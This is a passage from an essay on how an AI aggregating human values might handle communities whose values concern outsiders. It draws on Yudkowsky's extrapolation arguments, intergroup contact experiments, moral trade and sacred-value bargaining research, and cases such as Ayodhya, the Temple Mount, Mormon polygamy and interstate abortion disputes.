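Yudkowsky also favors starting with everyone together because people who had reflected together could still decide to live by separate wishes. But if an AI started from separate wishes, nobody could later revise the rules for how those wishes interact, so any mistake the programmers made in those rules would be permanent. He calls this a one-way hatch. He was writing about individuals, but the argument applies equally to communities. If the designers divided the shares badly, or gave A too little protection from B, no single community's values would provide a way to correct the mistake.

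The obvious objection to joint reflection is that designers who include outsiders because they expect them to soften A's view have already decided that the softer view is right. Yudkowsky condemns this kind of choice. He calls it gerrymandering to try one acceptable procedure after another to find the one that suits you best, and he says that "predetermining the outcome makes it a farce".

Yudkowsky defends including everyone with an argument that people can accept even if they disagree about where reflection would lead. He imagines Islamist terrorists who are building a superintelligent AI and are afraid of making a mistake. They ask themselves what advice they would give an atheist American Jew who was building one. That programmer would never agree to extrapolate only Muslims' values, so they would advise him to include the whole world, and they should then follow the same advice. The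 terrorists expect that everyone would see the truth of Islam after enough reflection, though Yudkowsky mentions the possibility that everyone would end up an atheist.

This defence persuades only people who expect their view to win a fair discussion. A strict community may avoid outsiders because it thinks contact corrupts even people who are right. Yudkowsky says an AI should extrapolate people in the way they would wish, and this community's members would wish to reflect without outsiders. To find out whether they would still wish this after meeting outsiders, the AI would have to model the contact they want to avoid. If it does not find out, it preserves a preference they may hold only because they have never met any outsiders, so separate reflection also builds in an answer.

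### Evidence from contact and conversation

Experiments can at least test whether meeting outsiders softens people's views of them. Most of this research concerns the contact hypothesis, which the psychologist Gordon Allport proposed in 1954. It holds that contact between groups reduces prejudice when the groups have equal status, share a goal, cooperate, and have the support of the authorities.

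The estimated effect of contact on prejudice has shrunk as the methods have improved. An influential review by Pettigrew and Tropp (2006) combined 515 studies, but according to FORRT's *Intergroup Contact Theory*, only about 5% were experiments. In the others, people with less prejudice may have sought more contact. Paluck, Green and Green (2019), in *What we have learned since Pettigrew and Tropp*, found only 27 experiments that measured results at least a day after the contact. Clochard (2026), in *Reducing Prejudice*, combined 61 experiments on contact in person and found signs that researchers had published favourable results more often than unfavourable ones. Lowe (2025), in *Has Intergroup Contact Delivered?*, reduced this problem by using only trials whose researchers had publicly registered their main outcomes in advance.

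| Studies combined | Average improvement, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 515 studies, mostly not experiments (2006) | 0.43 |
| 27 experiments with results after a day or more (2019) | 0.39 |
| 61 experiments on contact in person (2026) | 0.29 |
| The registered experiments among those 61 | 0.15 |
| 25 registered experiments on contact alone (2025) | 0.08 |
| 22 registered experiments on contact plus other help, such as training (2025) | 0.13 |

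A standard deviation measures how widely people's scores vary. Lowe explains that an effect of 0.08 standard deviations is like raising the share of people who give a tolerant answer from 50% to 54%. He also predicts that roughly a quarter of future programmes would have a negative effect.

For a community whose concern covers all outsiders, it matters whether a change extends beyond the people its members have met. Lowe found that effects on attitudes and behaviour toward the whole group were 0.14 to 0.20 standard deviations smaller than effects involving the people met, but only six trials of contact alone and six of contact with other help measured both. Clochard reports that contact works for both kinds of outcome, which is compatible with Lowe's finding because an effect on the whole group can be real but smaller.

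The clearest example is a trial with Iraqi Christians who had fled the Islamic State. Many suspected their Muslim neighbours of helping the attackers. In *Building social cohesion between Christians and Muslims through soccer in post-ISIS Iraq*, Mousa (2020) randomly gave Christian amateur football teams three extra players, either Muslims or fellow Christians, for a two-month league. Christians with Muslim teammates were 13 percentage points more likely to be willing to join a mixed team the next season and 26 points more likely to vote for a Muslim from another team for a sportsmanship prize. Six months later, they were 49 points more likely to be training with Muslims.

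Mousa detected no change in behaviour toward Muslim strangers. The players were no more likely to attend a mixed social event or to use a restaurant voucher in Mosul, a mostly Muslim city 40 minutes away. They were no more comfortable with Muslim neighbours and blamed Muslim civilians for Christian suffering as much as before. But their scores on a national unity index rose by 0.43 standard deviations, mainly because more of them saw Iraq's ethnic and religious divisions as arbitrary. So the trial changed how players treated Muslims in the league and what they believed about group divisions in general, but there was little sign that it changed their attitudes or behaviour toward Muslims outside the league.

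It is even less certain whether contact with one group improves attitudes to groups that a person has not met. *Secondary Transfer Effect of Contact* used German survey data and found this effect only for groups similar in stereotypes, status or stigma to the one people had met. In March 2026, EASP's *Meta-analysis on the Secondary Transfer Effect (STE)* was still asking researchers for unpublished data on the question.

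Lowe describes a trial that comes close to comparing joint reflection with solitary reflection. Rossiter and Carlson asked some Americans to discuss the 2020 election online with a supporter of the other party, and others to write an essay about it alone. Three days later, those who had talked felt 0.36 standard deviations less animosity toward the other party than those who had written. This supports the idea that reflecting alone can preserve hostility that conversation would reduce. But the researchers measured feelings about the other party, and someone can feel warmer toward its supporters while still wanting to forbid what they do.

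The terms of contact matter too. In a trial with Indian cricketers, Lowe found that playing in the same team as men of other castes improved relations, while playing against them seemed to worsen relations, though he could not estimate the harm precisely. In Mexico, Greene and colleagues paired supporters of rival parties on a short task, and the benefit lasted only when both partners' answers counted equally. At youth camps in West Bengal, Ghosh and colleagues placed boys in teams that were either 20% or 50% Muslim. More contact lowered the boys' willingness to play with a stranger from the other religion by 0.22 standard deviations, mainly among Hindus. "Together" could therefore mean many different procedures. Modelling A and B as teammates could give a different result from modelling them as rivals, and a designer would have to justify the choice without knowing what either community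 would want on reflection.

None of these experiments measures idealized reflection. The median programme in Lowe's review lasted one hour. Even the longest, which had Norwegian soldiers share rooms during eight weeks of training, did not give participants all the relevant facts, every serious argument or insight into their own motives. If someone's attitude doesn't change in eight weeks, that is weak evidence about what they would think after years of informed discussion. The experiments also mainly measured friendship, trust and prejudice, not conduct-anywhere concerns, so the woman in A who believes that God's command addresses everyone could have scored perfectly on all of them before the trial began.

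A change in attitude also does not show what a person would want on reflection. A Christian who comes to train with Muslims may have learned that his suspicions were false, or he may have grown used to company he would, on reflection, rather have avoided. An extrapolation procedure would have to count only the first as an improvement, but both would look the same in the trial's results.

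## Experiments and theory on bargaining over sacred values

If A still condemns B's images after reflection, it could offer B something to stop making them. In the one-sided game, B gains 1 from the images and A loses 2. B would accept any payment above 1, and A would pay any amount below 2 to stop the images. A payment of 1.5 raises A's payoff from −1 to −0.5 and B's from 1 to 1.5. The images stop without an override, and nobody has to add A's payoff to B's.

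The deal assumes that B has a settled right to make the images. If a shared rule let A forbid them, B would have to buy permission, and A would want at least 2 for something worth only 1 to B. No images would be made under either the deal or the rule, but A would end up with 1 under the rule instead of −0.5 under the deal. A might also refuse the deal on principle, because paying B concedes that B was entitled to make the images.

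B must also keep its promise, perhaps for centuries, and both communities must be willing to trade what they value for what the other offers. The figure of 2 measures A's horror by how much A would pay to end it. A poor community could feel the same horror as a rich one but be able to offer much less.

### Moral trade

In *Moral Trade* (2015), the philosopher Toby Ord gives a general account of such deals. In his main example, Victoria is a vegetarian because she wants to reduce animal suffering. Her friend Paul doesn't think animals matter morally, but he gives 10% of his income to help the world's poor. Victoria agrees to give 1% of her income to fight poverty if Paul stops eating meat. Each makes a small sacrifice that they would not have made for the other's cause alone, and each thinks the deal makes the world better.

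Ord defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. The trade is pure if both sides think the result is morally better, as Victoria and Paul do. It is mixed if one side gains in some other way, as a stranger would if Victoria paid them to become a vegetarian. A's payment to B would also be a mixed trade.

People can trade even when they want opposite things. In another of Ord's examples, Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign against gun control and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for it. They agree to send both sums to Oxfam instead, because their donations would have cancelled out. A and B could do the same with money they were about to spend on lobbying over the images, which would save them both money but leave the images where they were.

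In an early draft, *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, the political scientist Krzysztof Pelc extends Ord's idea to international politics. One of his examples is the Amazon Fund, through which Norway and other rich countries pay Brazil to reduce deforestation. Rich countries also often demand labour or human rights standards in modern trade agreements, and Pelc interprets this as offering access to their markets in return for conduct abroad that fits their own people's values. Critics see these demands as protection for domestic industries, and Pelc accepts that this is sometimes true. Labour standards are closer to A's wish than the Amazon Fund is, because the loss of a rainforest affects the climate everywhere, while a Norwegian who objects to how a Brazilian factory treats its workers may never be affected by it.

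Pelc argues that moral trade requires people to care about what others do. A Jewish and a Christian colleague who cover each other's holy days are making an ordinary trade, because neither cares whether the other works. He adds that people with moral views about others would always prefer that those others come to agree with them, so trade is only their second choice. For example, A would rather have B come to revere the prophet than have B stop in return for money.

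Ord considers lack of trust the main practical obstacle, and he distinguishes two kinds of trust. Factual trust is confidence that the other side is keeping its promise. Paul could eat meat in secret, and B could keep a hidden studio. The parties can check on each other, or both can deposit money that they lose if they cheat. Counterfactual trust is confidence that the other side would have acted differently without the deal. If Paul was about to give up meat anyway, Victoria gets nothing for her side of the deal. Ord thinks this kind is harder to establish, especially over long periods, because people often don't know what they would have done otherwise. A permanent ban would last far longer than the year or so he suggests.

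### How willing people say they are

Pelc tested whether Americans would accept a deal like Rebecca and Christopher's. In his first survey, 2,244 people imagined having $100 to give to their own side of a dispute. They could agree to give it instead to a charity, such as a children's hospital, if an opponent did the same. 86% agreed when the money would otherwise have gone to political parties, and 73% agreed when it would have gone to groups for or against abortion rights. In the last days of the 2024 presidential campaign, 83% of another 2,139 people accepted a similar deal between Democrats and Republicans. Strong partisans were less willing to accept than moderates (78% versus 88%).

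These are large majorities, but nobody gave up any money. The deal was also easier to accept than most exchanges between A and B would be. An opponent of abortion who agreed to it did not have to tolerate an abortion in return for payment, and no doctor had to stop performing abortions.

Before making the offer, Pelc told some participants that members of Congress trade votes on each other's bills. He expected this to make the deal seem normal, but it made people less willing to accept it. The effect was concentrated among those who judge acts by duties more than by consequences. When asked for their main reservation, 140 of the 1,122 people who considered the abortion deal said they would be betraying their beliefs, compared with 44 of the 1,122 who considered the party deal.

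### Money and symbolic concessions

Psychologists have studied this resistance for longer than economists have studied moral trade. *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) defines a sacred value as one that a community treats as having "infinite or transcendental significance" (quoted in Bet On It's *Tetlock the Prophet*). People who hold such a value refuse to compare it with ordinary goods. A taboo trade-off is an exchange that requires this comparison, such as putting a price on a life. In two of the paper's five studies, participants who considered trade-offs between sacred values and money expressed moral outrage and tried to reaffirm the threatened value, a response called moral cleansing.

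Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reports that people outraged by such a trade often go along with it once someone presents it as routine, or as a tragic choice between two important values. This suggests that some values are sacred mainly in what people say about them, and that a tactful buyer could still persuade people to trade them away.

*Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (Ginges, Atran and colleagues, 2007) is the best-known test of that idea outside the laboratory. The researchers surveyed 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. All the participants opposed compromise on the issues in the surveys. The researchers called participants moral absolutists if they also said that no benefit to their people, however great, could justify compromise.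 These absolutists made up 46% of the settlers, 54% of the students and roughly four in five of the refugees.

Each participant responded to one of three hypothetical peace deals, chosen at random. The first contained only the compromise, the second added a material benefit, and the third added a concession by the other side on something it held sacred. Each group took part in two such experiments, one of which appears here.

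| Group | The compromise | Added material benefit | Added symbolic concession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settlers | Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank | The United States pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up their claim to a right of return |
| Refugees | Palestinians give up the right to return to homes in Israel | The United States and the European Union pay Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |
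| Students | Palestinians give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | Israel pays each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for 10 years | Israel declares that it gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |

When the deal included a material benefit, participants who were not absolutists became less angry and less supportive of violence against it, as an economist would expect, while absolutists became angrier and more supportive of violence. The reaction was the same in versions where the added benefit was a life of peace and prosperity instead of money, so distaste for cash does not fully explain it.

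Symbolic concessions had the opposite effect on absolutists. The odds that a student would express intense anger and disgust fell by almost half, as did the odds that a refugee would report joy at hearing of a suicide attack. The odds that a settler would express intense support for violence fell by three quarters. Participants did not think the symbolic version was more likely to bring peace or a Palestinian state, so they seem to have cared about the concession itself. A Hamas spokesman, Ghazi Hamad, told an interviewer in 2006 that Israel should apologize for the Palestinians' "tragedy in 1948", and "then we can talk about negotiating" over the right of return.

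The evidence is limited because the deals were hypothetical and the researchers used one-tailed tests, which look for an effect only in the predicted direction and so make it easier to call a result significant. They also measured anger and support for violence, both of which may fall without people becoming willing to accept a deal.

The deals also asked participants to sell something sacred, whereas A would be buying. A devout community might raise money to pay B and think of the payment as a ransom or a gift to a holy cause, rather than as a sale of something sacred. The results apply more directly if B offers to pay A for its tolerance. They also apply if B's own practice is sacred to it, for example because its painters make the images as a religious duty or its citizens regard free expression as the basis of their nation. An offer of money might then make B more determined to continue.

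### Later fieldwork

Scott Atran, an anthropologist on the team, says the researchers have since found the same backfiring in interviews, experiments and surveys with Indonesians, Indians, Afghans and Iranians. The Dish's *Sacred Conflicts* (2012) quotes him as saying it happens with religious causes, such as Jerusalem and sharia, and with causes that were not religious at first, such as Iran's right to nuclear capability. According to a summary of the team's work reposted by NJB Repository (2013), conflict can turn ordinary political preferences into sacred values. If so, A and B would do better to bargain early, before years of dispute make the images sacred to B's citizens too.

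A more recent review, *What Sustains Wars*, draws on studies of fighters and warns that programmes to buy off committed extremists "could well backfire". This claim is more cautious than the original result. It also rests largely on Atran's own line of research, so it adds less than an independent replication would.

Some evidence from the same conflict is more favourable to bargaining. *Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict* asked representative samples of Israelis and Palestinians to value the components of possible peace deals. Both populations preferred 55 of the 256 combinations to the status quo. The most popular combinations offered practical benefits such as freedom of movement and prisoner releases, along with open access to holy sites for everyone and recognition of Israel as the nation state of the Jewish people.

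The two results are compatible, because a deal can appeal to a population as a whole even if its absolutists see it as a betrayal. The 2007 experiments also found many people who responded normally to material benefits. The popular deals combined such benefits with recognition, which resembles the symbolic concessions. But if an AI traded away a community's sacred claim because the average member approved, it would override the members who would never agree to the trade.

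Few of these studies distinguish sanctity and loyalty from other values. *Omission and Compromise*, an Italian study of taboo trade-offs, separated values by moral foundation. Participants on the left, in the centre and on the right could be equally unwilling to compromise on care and fairness, but they differed on loyalty, authority and sanctity. A negotiator therefore can't assume that everyone who holds a sanctity value will refuse to trade it, or that two communities will agree on which concessions are serious.

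### A ban that others will pay for

Even if B is willing to sell, A's members have to raise the money. Suppose A has 1,000 members, each of whom loses 2 from the images, and the images are worth 1,000 in total to B. If each member pays 1.5, B receives 1,500 and everyone gains. But a member who keeps their 1.5 still benefits, because B will receive 1,498.5 and stop showing the images anyway. If everyone reasons like this, nobody pays and the images continue.

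*Moral public goods are a big deal*, a 2026 essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, calls such things moral public goods. Many people want them to exist for moral reasons, whoever pays for them, and people who don't pay can enjoy them too. In 1962, the economist Milton Friedman described the problem of funding poverty relief: people might all be willing to contribute if everyone else did, but not without that assurance.

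Taxes solve the problem within A, but not among hundreds of separate communities that all want the images to end, since each would prefer the others to pay B. Forethought warns that a world of many independent governments, with nobody able to compel contributions, would fund such goods badly, and a partition is such a world. A common tax would help, but it would be a shared rule, and communities that don't mind the images, or that value B's freedom to make them, might have to pay too.

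One possible alternative is a voluntary assurance contract, under which people pay only if enough others sign. If everyone must sign, a single refusal ruins the deal, but if fewer must sign, each person can hope to benefit without paying. In one of Forethought's examples, 1,000 people each value a dollar spent on the common good at one cent, and the contract takes $1 from each signatory if at least 900 sign. If it succeeds, everyone gets a benefit worth $9. But if everyone signs with the same probability and nobody can gain by changing their own, it succeeds only about a third of the time. With 100 million people and a benefit of $900 each, it can succeed as rarely as once in 100,000 attempts if each person values the good little enough.

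Forethought also considers that a person who expects such a contract could avoid paying by altering their own mind to stop caring about the good. The organiser would then leave them out, and the others would pay for it. A devout community would probably regard altering one's mind this way as apostasy, but it could avoid payment in much the same way by pretending to be indifferent.

A would also have to buy from every community that makes images, perhaps a thousand of them. If A cares about the total number of images, each purchase helps. If A cares only about whether any images exist, the first 999 purchases are worthless without the last, and the last community to settle can demand almost everything A would pay for the complete ban.

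### Payment for threats

Paying for restraint can also create new offenders. Ord imagines someone who sees nothing wrong with eating meat and starts eating it in the hope that a vegetarian will pay them to stop. Similarly, suppose a third community, C, has no interest in images of A's prophet, and making a few would cost it 0.2 in paint and time. If C learns that A pays 1.5 for restraint, it can make the images, accept the payment and end up 1.3 better off. A has then paid to stop images that would not have existed without its offer. If A believes C's threat to make images, C can get the payment without making any.

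Ord doubts that such incentives would make moral trade harmful overall, because people would stop making offers in an area if they strongly believed the offers were making things worse. This reply works better for Victoria than for A. Victoria can stop paying new meat-eaters and lose only the benefit of future trades, but if A refuses to pay C, C may carry out its threat to show other communities that it is serious. If A stops making offers altogether, it also loses the honest bargain with B.

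A could announce that it will pay only communities that made images before a certain date. This would exclude C, but it would reward B for having offended A, and it would not deter threats of new offences that the announcement didn't cover. A would also have to keep refusing when refusal was painful. An AI that could predict what each community would have done without the offer might distinguish B from C more reliably, so part of the answer depends on the bargaining rules built into the AI.

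Pooling money for a ban may make threats worse. Forethought notes that a group able to act together for a shared goal may also be easier to threaten with something all its members dislike. It does not expect the group to be worse off overall by its own standards, because coordination also brings gains. But it adds that people who care mainly about preventing bad outcomes could lose on balance, since they face the threats but get less of the benefit. Many people with sanctity values are in that position. A's members want desecration not to happen, and there may be little else they would want a worldwide fund to buy.

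### Which concerns could be traded

The price and the currency depend on what the seller would give up, as well as on the buyer's concern.

| Concern about outsiders | What might be exchanged | Main obstacle | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Money or favours for keeping the conduct out of sight | Checking that it stays hidden | Theory only |
| Single object | Access, recognition or an apology | Claims that only exclusive possession would satisfy | Hypothetical deals in surveys |
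| Membership | Money for debts that a departing member leaves | Members who regard loyalty itself as beyond price | Theory only |
| Conduct anywhere, where the other side merely enjoys the act | Money or resources | Free riders, many sellers and threats | Theory, with loose parallels such as the Amazon Fund |
| Conduct anywhere, where the act is sacred to the other side | A sacrifice of equal seriousness | Duties that neither side may give up | Indirect, from the symbolic concessions |

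The last row matches the mutual game, in which A could give up its cattle sacrifice if B gave up its images. If the Israeli and Palestinian results carry over, trading one sacred thing for another should cause less outrage than a cash offer. Ord suggests in a footnote that a special currency that could buy only moral services might reduce people's anxiety about mixing the sacred with the ordinary. Nobody has shown that A's members would accept such a currency, or that they could get any from B in the one-sided game, where nothing A does offends B.

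Payment also gives a buyer less when the wish concerns other people's attitudes. If A wants only that B stop making images, A can get that by paying B. But if A wants foreigners to honour its dead, it might not think that paid mourners had done so. Ord points out that Aristotle thought people become just by doing what is just, even if they begin for the wrong reasons, so bought respect might in time become sincere. But A could only hope for this in later generations of B, and could not enforce it in a contract.

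The best-supported finding is that offering money can increase opposition among people asked to give up a claim they hold sacred. There is much weaker evidence about what would persuade them to agree. Symbolic concessions made absolutists less angry, but the absolutists never had to carry out a deal. Similarly, an apology from B might make A less willing to fight over the images while B continued to make them.

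## Cases in which communities kept separate rules

Unlike the participants in the bargaining experiments, real communities have had to live with their arrangements. In disputes where a value about outsiders put separate rules under pressure, some of those rules survived, while others were replaced by a shared rule, a bargain or an override.

The best-known cases exaggerate how often separate rules break down, because a riot or a lawsuit leaves court papers and newspaper reports, while two towns that have ignored each other's customs for centuries leave almost no records. Governments also rarely act for moral reasons alone. A ruler who defends a holy place may want votes, land or a quarrel with a neighbour, so we can't use the ruler's actions to judge how much the believers cared.

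### Holy places with two claimants

In *What Is Sacred Space?*, a chapter of his book *War on Sacred Grounds*, the political scientist Ron Hassner traces these conflicts to what believers expect from a holy place. They go there to communicate with a god, receive blessings and find meaning. Because they believe the god is present, they regard wrong conduct there as desecration, so the community marks the boundary, decides who may enter and supervises worship. If two communities do this at the same site, each one's rules tend to exclude the other.

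Kono (2017), in *Sacred Space Conflicts*, a critical conference paper, sets out the three features that make such a place indivisible in Hassner's view:

- Cutting it up would reduce its value. (Integrity)
- Both sides mean the same place. (Boundary)
- Nothing else can replace it. (Nonfungibility)

All three depend on what believers perceive. Hassner accepts that a third party can sometimes force a division, but he expects it to satisfy nobody and to break down when the balance of power shifts. Kono objects that any physical place can be divided, and suspects that states and their institutions determine which disputes turn violent. He would keep certain religious claims out of the negotiations. That might make a division easier to agree on, but only by ignoring the values that led people to fight over the place.

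Many Hindus believe that the god Ram was born at a site in the Indian town of Ayodhya where a mosque, the Babri Masjid, stood from the sixteenth century. After riots in 1856–57, the British administration put up a railing to separate Muslims, who prayed in the mosque, from Hindus, who worshipped in the courtyard outside. The railing gave each community somewhere to pray, but it didn't end the Hindu claim to the inside. According to extracts from the final court judgment published by The Wire, Hindu pilgrims went on making offerings from the railing toward the place under the central dome that they held most sacred.

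The division lasted about 90 years, longer than Hassner's account would suggest, and ended soon after the British left India. One night in December 1949, 50 or 60 people placed Hindu idols under the central dome. The authorities took control of the inner courtyard and allowed worship of the idols, but Muslims could no longer use the mosque. In December 1992, a crowd destroyed the building in violation of a court order.

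In 2010, the Allahabad High Court tried partition again, giving a third of the site each to Muslims, Hindus and the Nirmohi Akhara, a Hindu religious order that claimed the right to manage the temple. The Supreme Court of India rejected this in 2019 because nobody had sued for a division of the land, and because the High Court had given shares to two parties after ruling that they had filed their claims too late. The judges also thought that splitting a site of only 1,500 square yards would not bring lasting peace.

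The judges awarded the whole site for a temple because they found the evidence of Hindu possession stronger, and they said their decision rested on evidence, not faith. But they found that Muslims had never abandoned the mosque and had lost it unlawfully. As restitution, they ordered the government to provide five acres elsewhere for a new mosque.

Five acres is about 16 times the area of the disputed site, which would be generous compensation if only land mattered. The government chose a plot in the village of Dhannipur, about 25 km from where the old mosque stood, according to Maurya's *Why Ayodhya's Mosque Project Is Changing Course*. The mosque's foundation also planned a hospital, a library and a community kitchen, but by mid-2026 it had collected only about 15 million rupees, and its chairman spoke of "a disinterest from the community". In November 2026, it filed plans for a three-storey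 mosque of 3,500 square feet (Amar Ujala, 2026, in Hindi). Building will start only after the fire service, the pollution board and other departments approve. The temple at the original site opened in January 2024.

The lack of donations fits Hassner's claim that nothing can replace a holy place, but people may also give little to the mosque because it is far from where they live. Frontline, an Indian magazine, notes that supporters of the ruling took the absence of street protests as a sign of its legitimacy, while critics thought the court had failed to protect a minority from the majority. The absence of protests is poor evidence of consent, because the people who lost had already seen a crowd demolish their mosque. Ayodhya ended in an override with compensation, from which the losing side has so far gained little.

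Jerusalem has kept more of its divisions. The most disputed site is a walled platform that Jews call the Temple Mount and Muslims call the Haram al-Sharif, or noble sanctuary. It was the site of the ancient Jewish temples and now holds the Dome of the Rock and the al-Aqsa Mosque. After Israel captured the area in 1967, it left daily management of the platform to the Waqf, an Islamic trust linked to Jordan. Jews could visit but not pray there. Hassner's page *holy places* lists the 1967 arrangement among the more successful compromises.

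A Jewish sanctity rule helped the arrangement. Israel's Chief Rabbinate forbade Jews to enter any part of the platform, because they might step on the site of the temple's innermost room while ritually impure. As long as most observant Jews obeyed, their own rule kept them out of a place that Muslims wanted to reserve for Muslim worship. The two sides disagreed completely about who owned the site but roughly agreed about who should walk on it. That agreement has weakened as more religious Jews have come to believe that they may go up and pray.

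In August 2026, police let Jewish men pray on the Temple Mount with prayer books for the first time, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Jewish men permitted to pray on Temple Mount with prayer books*. The German report *Polizei erlaubt Tempelberg-Besuch mit Siddur* (Israelnetz, 2026) notes that the status quo still forbade non-Muslims to pray there. On the Jewish new year in September, several hundred worshippers prayed for almost four hours from booklets that the police had approved. JNS's *Jewish worshippers pray, sound shofar on Temple Mount on Rosh Hashanah* adds that officers removed people who blew the ritual horn, though a participant said the officers let them finish first. The following month, Tahel (2026), in *״אנחנו הריבון, גם בהר הבית״* ("We are sovereign, on the Temple Mount too"), described a year of changes made without a government decision or a vote in parliament. Prime Minister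 Netanyahu maintained that the status quo had not changed.

Muslim authorities see each change at the Al-Aqsa compound as a loss of the whole site. The Waqf claims sole authority over all 144 dunams (about 36 acres) as a place of worship for Muslims only, according to Yeni Şafak's *Israeli settlers storm Al-Aqsa Mosque compound for Sukkot*. The Waqf counted more than 1,700 Jewish visitors on one day of the autumn holidays. When activists asked Israel's Supreme Court to open the site to Jews on Saturdays, the Palestinian governorate of Jerusalem objected to any division of days or hours. *الأقصى أمام مخطط جديد.. والسبت بوابة الاقتحامات*, from the strongly partisan outlet Felesteen, reports that the governorate fears a timetable would lead to a permanent division of the mosque.

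That fear has a precedent in Hebron, 30 km away. In 1994 an Israeli settler murdered 29 Muslim worshippers at the shrine that Jews call the Cave of the Patriarchs and Muslims call the Ibrahimi Mosque. Israel then divided the building between the two communities. Each has its own part, and on ten days a year each has the whole building to itself. Soldiers guard the division, which has lasted three decades although neither side regards it as just.

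Breger (2021) observes that many people on both sides of the Jerusalem dispute see anything short of absolute control as having nothing. Some religious people also think that a sacred place loses its holiness if someone from the other side sets foot there, so a timetable for sharing it can't satisfy them.

Many Christians believe that the Church of the Holy Sepulchre in Jerusalem contains the sites of Jesus's death and resurrection. Emmett, a geographer, describes how Greek Orthodox, Roman Catholic, Armenian and Coptic Christians have shared it for more than a century, with their holdings scattered among one another's. An Ottoman decree of 1852 fixed each community's rights, and two Muslim families look after the key and the door. Monks still fight over steps and processions, most famously in a televised brawl in 2008, but the system has survived three changes of government.

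Hassner thinks coexistence is possible only at minor shrines, where it matters least. The Holy Sepulchre is hard to fit into this view, since he ranks it among the most central places in Christianity. But the communities that share it belong to one religion, and each cares more about gaining space and precedence than about stopping the others' prayers. They have a single-object concern, but they don't believe that the others' worship is itself a desecration.

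Larger territories may be easier to divide than shrines. Sosis, in *Why Sacred Lands Are Not Indivisible*, argues that people know exactly where a temple or a cemetery ends, but usually have only an abstract idea of a holy land. That idea may not match the disputed ground closely, so they can keep it intact while giving up some of the ground. He points out that Israeli governments from 1972 declared Gaza eternally united with Israel, but Israel transferred Gaza's government to the Palestinians in 1993 and removed its own settlers in 2005. Soldiers had to carry many of those settlers out, so a nation's willingness to reinterpret its idea of the land does little to help the members who take that idea most literally. This suggests that in a partition among communities, regional borders would cause less trouble than a few small sites inside them.

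Goddard (2010) argues that indivisibility can have real effects even when politics produced it. If so, designers could not make a permanent list of indivisible sites, because a dispute over a new border could create more.

### Mormon polygamy

Distance protected the Mormons of Utah for about a generation. After mobs drove them out of Missouri and Illinois, they began settling about a thousand miles to the west, beside the Great Salt Lake, in 1847. In 1852, church leaders publicly acknowledged that some Mormon men had several wives.

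Most Americans would never see a polygamous household, but the Republican Party's 1856 platform called on Congress to ban both polygamy and slavery in the territories, describing them as "twin relics of barbarism". John Stuart Mill objected three years later that the Mormons had moved to a remote corner of the earth to be left alone. Congress increased pressure on them in stages.

| Year | Measure | Effect |
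|---|---|---|
| 1862 | Morrill Anti-Bigamy Act | Made bigamy a crime in the territories, but juries in Utah were unlikely to convict |
| 1879 | *Reynolds v. United States* | The Supreme Court ruled that the Constitution protected religious belief but not the practice of polygamy |
| 1882 | Edmunds Act | Made living with more than one woman a crime and barred polygamists from voting, juries and public office |
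| 1887 | Edmunds–Tucker Act | Dissolved the church as a corporation, allowed the government to seize much of its property and took the vote from all women in Utah |
| May 1890 | *Late Corporation v. United States* | The Supreme Court upheld the seizure |

In September 1890, the church's president, Wilford Woodruff, announced that he would obey the law and advise members to do the same. Utah became a state in 1896, after adopting a constitution that banned polygamous marriage forever, as Congress required.

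The federal government overrode the Mormon church's rules on marriage, though the outcome was somewhat like a bargain. By 1890, the government had imprisoned more than a thousand men, and the church faced the loss of its temples. Statehood for Utah was a real benefit, but the church accepted it under threat. Some families moved to Mexico and Canada to keep their households together, so the campaign stopped openly practised polygamy in the United States but not everywhere.

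Many opponents believed that polygamy degraded women. Congress claimed to be protecting Utah's women, but it also took away their right to vote. Other opponents feared a church that dominated the territory's courts, elections and trade. The Mormons' separate marriage rules also had no legal foundation, because Utah was a territory that Congress could govern directly, while states made their own marriage laws. Once enough people in the rest of the country wanted a shared rule, distance was the only obstacle, and the railway reduced it when it reached Utah in 1869.

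### Abortion across state lines

American states have far stronger legal protection than territories, and abortion has tested that protection since the *Dobbs* decision let each state set its own abortion law in June 2022. About a dozen states soon banned nearly all abortions, while others added protections for abortion. Patients, doctors, money and pills now cross state borders, whereas the voting model of regional rules assumes that people perform the disputed act where they live and that only distress crosses the border.

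The first question was whether people could travel to another state for an abortion. In *Dobbs*, Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote separately that a state could not stop its residents from doing so, because the Constitution protects interstate travel. Alabama's attorney general later suggested that he might prosecute people who helped women travel, but in 2025 a federal judge ruled that he could not. The rule that people may leave has mostly held so far. It is a shared rule in the sense used here because it binds even states that regard the journey as a way of getting a child killed.

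Abortion pills sent by mail are harder to assign to one state's rules. A doctor in New York can consult online with a patient in Texas and mail her pills that end an early pregnancy. New York and seven other states have shield laws that protect such doctors wherever the patient is. Officials in those eight states refuse to help with investigations, arrests or lawsuits by states that ban the treatment.

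Dr Margaret Carpenter of New York became the main test case. Texas sued her in December 2024 for sending abortion pills to a woman near Dallas. A Texas judge ordered her to pay more than $100,000, but a New York county clerk refused to register the judgment. A Louisiana grand jury indicted her in January 2025 over pills for a teenager, and New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, refused to extradite her. In January 2026, California's governor refused Louisiana's request to extradite another doctor.

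The legal arguments depend on where the act took place. The Constitution requires states to return a person who flees from justice in another state, but Carpenter had not fled from Louisiana, because she sent the pills from elsewhere. It also requires states to respect each other's court judgments, which helps Texas more. Texas has since passed a law, in force from December 2025, that lets private citizens sue for at least $100,000 when someone makes or sends the pills.

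Texas and New York can each sincerely say that the other has broken the partition. Texas regards the abortion as an act in Texas, so it sees New York as preventing it from governing its own territory. New York believes Texas is trying to punish a doctor outside its territory, because it regards the prescription as medical care in New York. A border between communities can't resolve this dispute unless they also agree on which side of it an act belongs.

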